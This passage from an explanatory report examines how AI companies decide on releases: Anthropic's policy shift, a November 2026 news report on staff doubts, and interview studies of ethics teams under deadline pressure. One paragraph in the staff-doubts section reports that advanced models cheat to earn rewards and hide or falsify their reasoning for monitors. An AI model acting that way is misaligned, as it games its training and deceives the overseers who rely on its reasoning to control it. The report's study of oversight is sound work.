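The exception makes the change smaller than it looks, but the default still matters. Under the old policy, Anthropic started from strong safeguards and needed a reason to weaken them, while now it starts from weaker ones and adds more if competitors do so or if it has a clear lead. When people disagree shortly before a launch, Anthropic is likely to keep the default, because changing it takes time and someone has to argue for the change.

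Instead of the commitment, Anthropic publishes a list of safety goals and, every three to six months, a report on the risks from its models, including some that it uses only internally. It describes the goals as public targets, not hard commitments. Outside experts must review the reports in some circumstances, but Anthropic mostly judges its own progress. In April it clarified that it remained free to pause whenever it thought appropriate. Anthropic can therefore still stop a release, but an employee who wants a delay has no rule to cite.

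### Staff doubts in November 2026

By late 2026, some AI company employees were questioning whether safeguards could make the next models safe enough to release. In *AI employees sound alarm*, published by Axios on 24 November, Mills (2026) reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones, and that many employees no longer believed these could be released safely. She spoke to more than two dozen people familiar with the internal debates.

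Employees were worried about controlling the models. Models trained by trial and error get better at cheating to earn a reward, and the most advanced ones reportedly hide their reasoning or write a misleading version for the monitors. Some people thought the companies should keep such models for internal use, and others thought the companies should stop training new ones. Employees also feared that executives would put profits ahead of safety.

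OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. It did not specify the requirements, but its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September, had argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any of their most advanced reinforcement learning runs. Anthropic's spokesperson said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company might slow down or hold a model back "even when it costs us". The spokesperson also said Anthropic had delayed the first stage of training for a recent model to improve security.

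Two dozen sources are a lot for a story like this, but too few to show what most of the thousands of people at these companies think. Some of the sources believed that researchers could solve the problem. The companies' leaders have said similar things publicly, so the technical worry is more credible than the prediction that executives will ignore it.

Anthropic is right that holding back a release would not be enough, because the main model in the Hugging Face breach was an internal prototype. A company that doesn't release its strongest model avoids misuse by customers, but it may publish less about the model and face fewer outside tests.

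### What made it easier to wait

With Opus 4 and Astra, a threshold written in advance gave staff a reason to act before anyone had proved that either model was dangerous. The experts who disliked the GPT-4o update in April 2025 had no such rule to cite. Because Anthropic knew its rule in advance, it also had time to build its filters and comply without delaying the launch.

The decisive consideration for the open-weight model was that OpenAI could never take it back. The same reasoning applies to weapons and large cyberattacks even when a company can withdraw the model, because doing so would not undo an attack. The reasoning is harder to apply to slower harms, such as flattery that worsens someone's mental health, because each conversation looks harmless and the company can tell itself it will fix the problem later.

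Limited releases made it easier to be cautious with Mythos Preview and Astra. A company that limits a release can still announce its model, learn from real use and help the people best placed to reduce the danger. Microsoft had a similar option with Recall, which it could remove from the new laptops without delaying them. Limited release works well when the danger is hacking, because defenders need the same ability as attackers. It would work less well for a chatbot that harms one vulnerable user in 100,000, because a small group of vetted companies would probably never see the problem.

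OpenAI's two delays were also short, at about three weeks for the open-weight model and less than four for Astra. Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview when it expected competitors to need at least six months to catch up. Neither company has yet had to hold back a model while a less careful rival overtook it, and both have written policies that would let them release the model in that situation.

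## What interviews with product and safety staff show

Most of the launches described so far became widely known because something went wrong, somebody complained or a company explained its own decision. Ordinary launches attract less attention, but researchers have interviewed many people who build AI products or check them for harm. The interviewees worked mostly on systems less powerful than GPT-4o and worried more about unfairness and privacy than about weapons or cyberattacks, but they describe many of the same problems.

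### What has improved and what has not

Deng, Balayn and colleagues (2026) reviewed 161 studies of "responsible AI", a broad term for work on safety, fairness, privacy, transparency and similar concerns, in *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry*. They started with 45 papers they already knew, searched academic databases, and followed citations until they found nothing new. They included only peer-reviewed research published between 2018 and August 2025 that involved people working on AI in industry, and left out studies of software developers in general.

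The review found progress. Until about 2022, tests for unfairness often depended on one keen employee, and many practitioners had never done any. In studies published since 2023, practitioners more often describe regular tests, specialist jobs and written company policies. One researcher interviewed the same 26 people in 2020 and 2023, and they thought companies had come to take AI ethics more seriously. Interviewing the same people twice gives better evidence of change than comparing two different groups, though it still measures people's impressions.

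Companies have been less willing to give this work time and money. In more than 120 of the 161 papers, it had a lower priority than other AI development. Staff often had to fit it into timelines and budgets that product teams or model developers had set, and some had time only for superficial bias tests. Leaders often resisted when the work would cost money or delay a launch. Some practitioners feared that a lack of time was turning their reviews into box-ticking.

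### Working to the product team's timetable

Ahlawat, Winecoff and Mayer (2024), in *Minimum Viable Ethics*, describe in detail how ethics teams negotiate with product teams. Between February and July 2023, they interviewed 26 people in the United States who worked, or had recently worked, on AI ethics at eight technology companies. Most were engineers, researchers or product managers, the people who decide what a product team works on and prepare its product for release.

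The ethics teams could usually measure a problem, but the product teams decided whether to fix it. An applied scientist said that the ethics team for one major launch was told, in effect, that it had three months before the release and that "It doesn't matter what you find or what you think." The company already had clear ethics guidelines and release procedures. Three months is much longer than the week OpenAI's staff had to test GPT-4o for catastrophic risks, but extra time is of little use if the findings can't change the product.

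Some ethics staff did not know how much time they had before a release. A product manager whose team tried to track release schedules said other teams sometimes kept their dates secret. Without a date, an ethics team can't tell which fixes are still possible or negotiate over what must be finished before the launch.

The applied scientist also said that product teams had not given the company's own ethics staff a connection to the product that behaved like the version customers would use. To test it properly, the staff had to write their own programs to collect its answers. Outside evaluators often face a similar problem because they have to test early versions of a model.

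Participants also described how a late start narrowed the choice of safety measures. One said that product teams nearly always thought about responsible AI at the end of development, so this participant concentrated on fixes that were still possible then instead of recommending, for example, that the company collect new data. This supports the prediction that a short testing window favours measures a company can add at the end. Such measures can also be poorly tested. One company introduced a blocklist across all its systems before public demonstrations of forthcoming products, and the blocklist broke some of the systems.

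Product staff sometimes ask for help too late. Varanasi and Goyal (2023), in *It is currently hodgepodge*, interviewed 23 practitioners at 10 organisations. When their team hoped to publish in about a month, one content designer would ask a more experienced colleague for the "bare minimum" the team could do. Sometimes the colleague replied that the work would take a month or much longer. Some companies had central teams to advise on such questions, but staff did not always know about these teams or how to reach them.

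### How ethics teams win and lose arguments

Ahlawat and colleagues found three things that helped ethics staff get changes made. The most effective was arguing that the law required the change. One participant said that a single lawyer citing a regulation could override any amount of disagreement from executives. Ethics staff also succeeded when they could present a harm as a product fault that might drive customers away, such as a chatbot making things up. During an election or a public scandal, companies temporarily gave ethics staff more control, and some emergency fixes grew into longer projects.

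When none of these arguments applied, ethics teams usually did not get the changes they asked for. A product manager who worked on fairness said there was "virtually no way" to get a problem fixed if it posed no near-term legal risk and the fix would clearly make the product perform worse. Projects that would help only a small group of users were also hard to justify. Staff learned to expect this and asked for less. A company that counted only the requests its product teams refused would therefore underestimate how much safety work it was losing.

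The title *Minimum Viable Ethics* adapts "minimum viable product", a software term for the simplest version of a product that a company can release and then improve. Minimum viable ethics is the narrow set of measures that a company will accept because they satisfy regulators, improve the product or limit a scandal. These measures do not address harms that are legal, do not reduce sales and have not yet been reported in the press.

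Some participants accepted this division of power. The scientist who had been given three months thought product managers were right to make the final decision, because they also had to consider a model's cost and its benefits to users. Others thought their companies needed to see how people used a product before deciding which risks were acceptable. But at least two participants said their companies had already known about problems that made the news after a launch and had chosen not to fix them first.

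### Who thinks the risk is theirs

For *Where Responsible AI meets Reality* (2021), Rakova, Yang and colleagues interviewed 26 people, 21 of them in the United States, at 19 organisations in late 2019. Eleven volunteered for responsible AI work on top of their official jobs, and 14 worked on it alone. Work got lost because nobody was sure who should do it, and one interviewee said that new concerns were met with the question "Whose job is this?" Companies usually acted only under outside pressure, such as bad publicity.

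By 2023, 21 of the 26 people in *Minimum Viable Ethics* were full-time employees. The comparison exaggerates the change, because Ahlawat and colleagues looked for people with job titles such as "AI ethics". But the review of 161 studies also found many more specialist jobs. Companies have become clearer about who should look for a problem, but much less clear about who must fix it or who can delay a release.

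Other staff often assume that the product manager has that power. In *Guardrails versus Gatekeepers*, Smith, Luka and colleagues (2026) asked product managers themselves, interviewing 25 in the United States and surveying 303 people in product jobs, mostly in the United States and Britain. About half of the survey respondents described themselves as product managers, and the rest worked in areas such as marketing and design.

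The product managers in this study saw themselves more as guardrails than as gatekeepers. They upheld standards that senior leaders had set and left the ethical decisions to those leaders or to specialist teams. Earlier research had portrayed product managers as gatekeepers who decide whether an ethical concern affects a product. One manager, whom the study calls Peter, said that many teams handled a product before release and admitted to "trusting my colleagues have already approved this". Another said that promotions depended heavily on releasing products.

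The survey asked about the responsible use of generative AI, which produces text, images or code.

| Answer | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| It is unclear what "responsibility" looks like | 77% |
| We lack resources or tools | 46% |
| We lack incentives | 37% |
| I have taken steps to protect data privacy | 47% |
| I have tested for unfairness or bias | 30% |
| I have audited the AI tools | 25% |
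| I have done adversarial testing or red teaming | 14% |
| I have taken none of the listed actions | 20% |

These figures are approximate. For example, 27% of respondents reported no challenges and 77% reported a lack of clarity. These add up to 104%, so either some respondents gave contradictory answers or the published figures contain an error.

People were more likely to report each kind of action if their company had committed leaders, written principles or a policy on generative AI. Clear incentives mattered mainly for actions that need money or teamwork, such as audits. The largest effect was on red teaming, where a company policy multiplied the odds by 14.4. Smith and colleagues describe this as making red teaming 14 times more likely, but that treats odds as probabilities. If 5% of people without a policy did red teaming, the odds would be 1 to 19. Multiplying those odds by 14.4 gives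 a probability of about 43%, which is nearly nine times as high.

A policy may not be the cause either, since a company that cares about safety may both write policies and pay for red teaming. Smith and colleagues give delaying a release as an example of an action that needs a company's support, but their survey covered eight other actions, so its results cannot show what makes a manager willing to miss a release date.

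For *Supporting Industry Computing Researchers*, Deng, Barocas and Vaughan (2025) interviewed 25 researchers with industry experience, who had worked at 12 companies between them. Many left product teams to deal with harms from the technology they developed, although they often could not see when or how those teams would use their research.

A risk could therefore pass from researchers to product managers, then to specialists with no authority over the release. No study here followed a single risk through all these groups at one company, so this path is an inference from several samples.

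### One concern from discovery to launch

In *Minimum Viable Ethics*, the same applied scientist, who had worked on the release of a generative AI product, gives an example of how an ownership gap can develop.

The ethics team assessed the possible harms and worried that people would misuse the product, so it wanted to restrict certain kinds of sensitive requests and answers. The product team refused any such restriction because it considered the ability to handle these requests an exciting feature that would help sell the product. After negotiations, the product team kept the disputed feature but accepted the ethics team's stricter recommendations for other parts of the system.

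The ethics team's job was to worry about misuse, but only the product team, whose job was to make something that sold, could hold back the feature. This is an ownership gap if nobody with power over the release had to answer for misuse. If the company's executives would have held the product managers responsible, the risk had an owner and the ethics team lost the argument. It is unclear from the scientist's account which was the case, and the account does not cover whether anyone misused the feature after the launch.

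The dispute was about the value of a feature, and nobody is reported to have blamed a deadline for the result. Another month might have let the ethics team collect better evidence of misuse, but would not have given the team more authority. Similarly, experts disliked the 2025 update to GPT-4o before its release but had no power to stop it.

### What interviews can show about deadlines

Of the 161 studies in the review, 106 used interviews and 28 used surveys. Only three observed people at work, using contextual inquiry, and only two ran controlled experiments.

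Interviews are good at revealing things that companies don't publish, such as secret release dates and inadequate test access. Staff at many companies describe similar problems, so those in the famous cases probably weren't unique to OpenAI, Microsoft or Meta. But interviews can't show how common the problems are, because the participants are volunteers. People who are frustrated with their employer have more reason to talk to a researcher, and several of the people interviewed for *Minimum Viable Ethics* had been laid off.

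Other biases could make companies look better. A large technology company invited its own staff and partners to the product manager interviews, and Google funded the study. Both could have made participants more careful about what they said, although the researchers promised that the company would not see their answers. Five of the review's nine authors work at Microsoft Research.

The evidence is also weaker than the figure of more than 120 papers suggests. The field is small, so different studies may include interviews with some of the same people, and researchers who know the earlier findings may ask questions that lead to similar answers.

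The evidence comes mainly from Western countries. Deng and colleagues count 130 papers with participants in the United States, or about 80%, but elsewhere in their review they give the American share as 38%. Either way, the United States is the best-represented country, and only nine papers included people from Asia. They also found little research on generative AI or on companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. The interviews for four of the five smaller studies described here took place before OpenAI released GPT-4o. They may be a poor guide to today's launches, which involve more capable models and more formal safety rules.

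Interviews cannot easily show that a deadline caused a company to leave out a safety measure. Researchers would need to know what the same team would have done with more time, and an interviewee can only give an opinion. Staff also complain about too little money, too few colleagues, weak incentives and a lack of authority. These problems tend to accompany time pressure, because a company that gives safety work a low priority will probably also give it little time. People may also find it easier to say that they ran out of time than that their managers did not care.

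A company could separate these causes by bringing ethics staff into some randomly chosen projects during design and into others a month before launch, then comparing which fixes reached customers. Researchers could also study launches that slipped for unrelated reasons, such as a late hardware delivery. If safety staff got more problems fixed in the extra weeks, lack of time was probably part of the difficulty. If they found more problems but the product team still refused to fix them, lack of authority mattered more.

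### Remedies that staff say helped

| Remedy | What practitioners reported | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Early involvement | Ethics teams that knew product plans could choose their work better, while late changes took substantial extra development | Fairly consistent interviews, but no measurements of the finished products |
| Executive backing | Leaders helped ethics staff win disputes and made reviews compulsory | Interviews and a survey agree, but neither can prove cause |
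| Compulsory reviews before release | Product teams expected the review and had to think about harms beforehand | Interviews at companies with established procedures |
| Authority to block | Workshop participants wanted people at several levels to have a veto | A proposal that the workshop did not test |
| Standard tests in engineers' existing tools | More teams measured problems such as unfairness | Evidence of more testing, but not of more fixes |

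Raising concerns early in development allows time for a redesign, but it can depend on individuals doing unpaid extra work. Some of the people whom Varanasi and Goyal interviewed did this on top of their normal jobs. They thought it reduced harm, but it left them overworked, and a few practitioners gave up their responsible AI work.

Executive backing has the strongest evidence of these remedies, since both interviews and survey answers support it. At some companies, release reviews were voluntary at first, and ethics staff had to chase product teams to take part. The reviews became compulsory only with leaders' support. But a company can withdraw that support quickly. One participant in *Minimum Viable Ethics* feared that an ethics team's work could be "wiped out overnight" if executives changed their minds or money ran short.

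The case for a veto rests mostly on reasoning. Rakova and colleagues presented their early findings at a machine learning conference and asked 13 groups of attendees to suggest improvements for a fictional company. Several groups wanted employees, internal committees, and outside investors and board members to be able to stop a project without being overruled by other interests. Nobody tested whether such a veto would prevent harm or how many useful products it would stop. In the interviews, the closest thing to a working veto was a lawyer saying that the law required a change.

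A compulsory review is weaker than a veto. It gave ethics staff more bargaining power, but the scientist whose findings "didn't matter" worked at a company that required such a review. Deng and colleagues report that formal review boards are rare and often lack clear authority.

Companies could collect better evidence from their own records. Ahlawat and colleagues suggest counting how often an update exceeds the limit on a fairness test but the company approves it anyway. If this happens regularly, the test is only a tracking evaluation, even if the company calls it a requirement. Companies could also check whether these approvals become more common in the weeks before a planned release, which would be more direct evidence of deadline pressure than more interviews.
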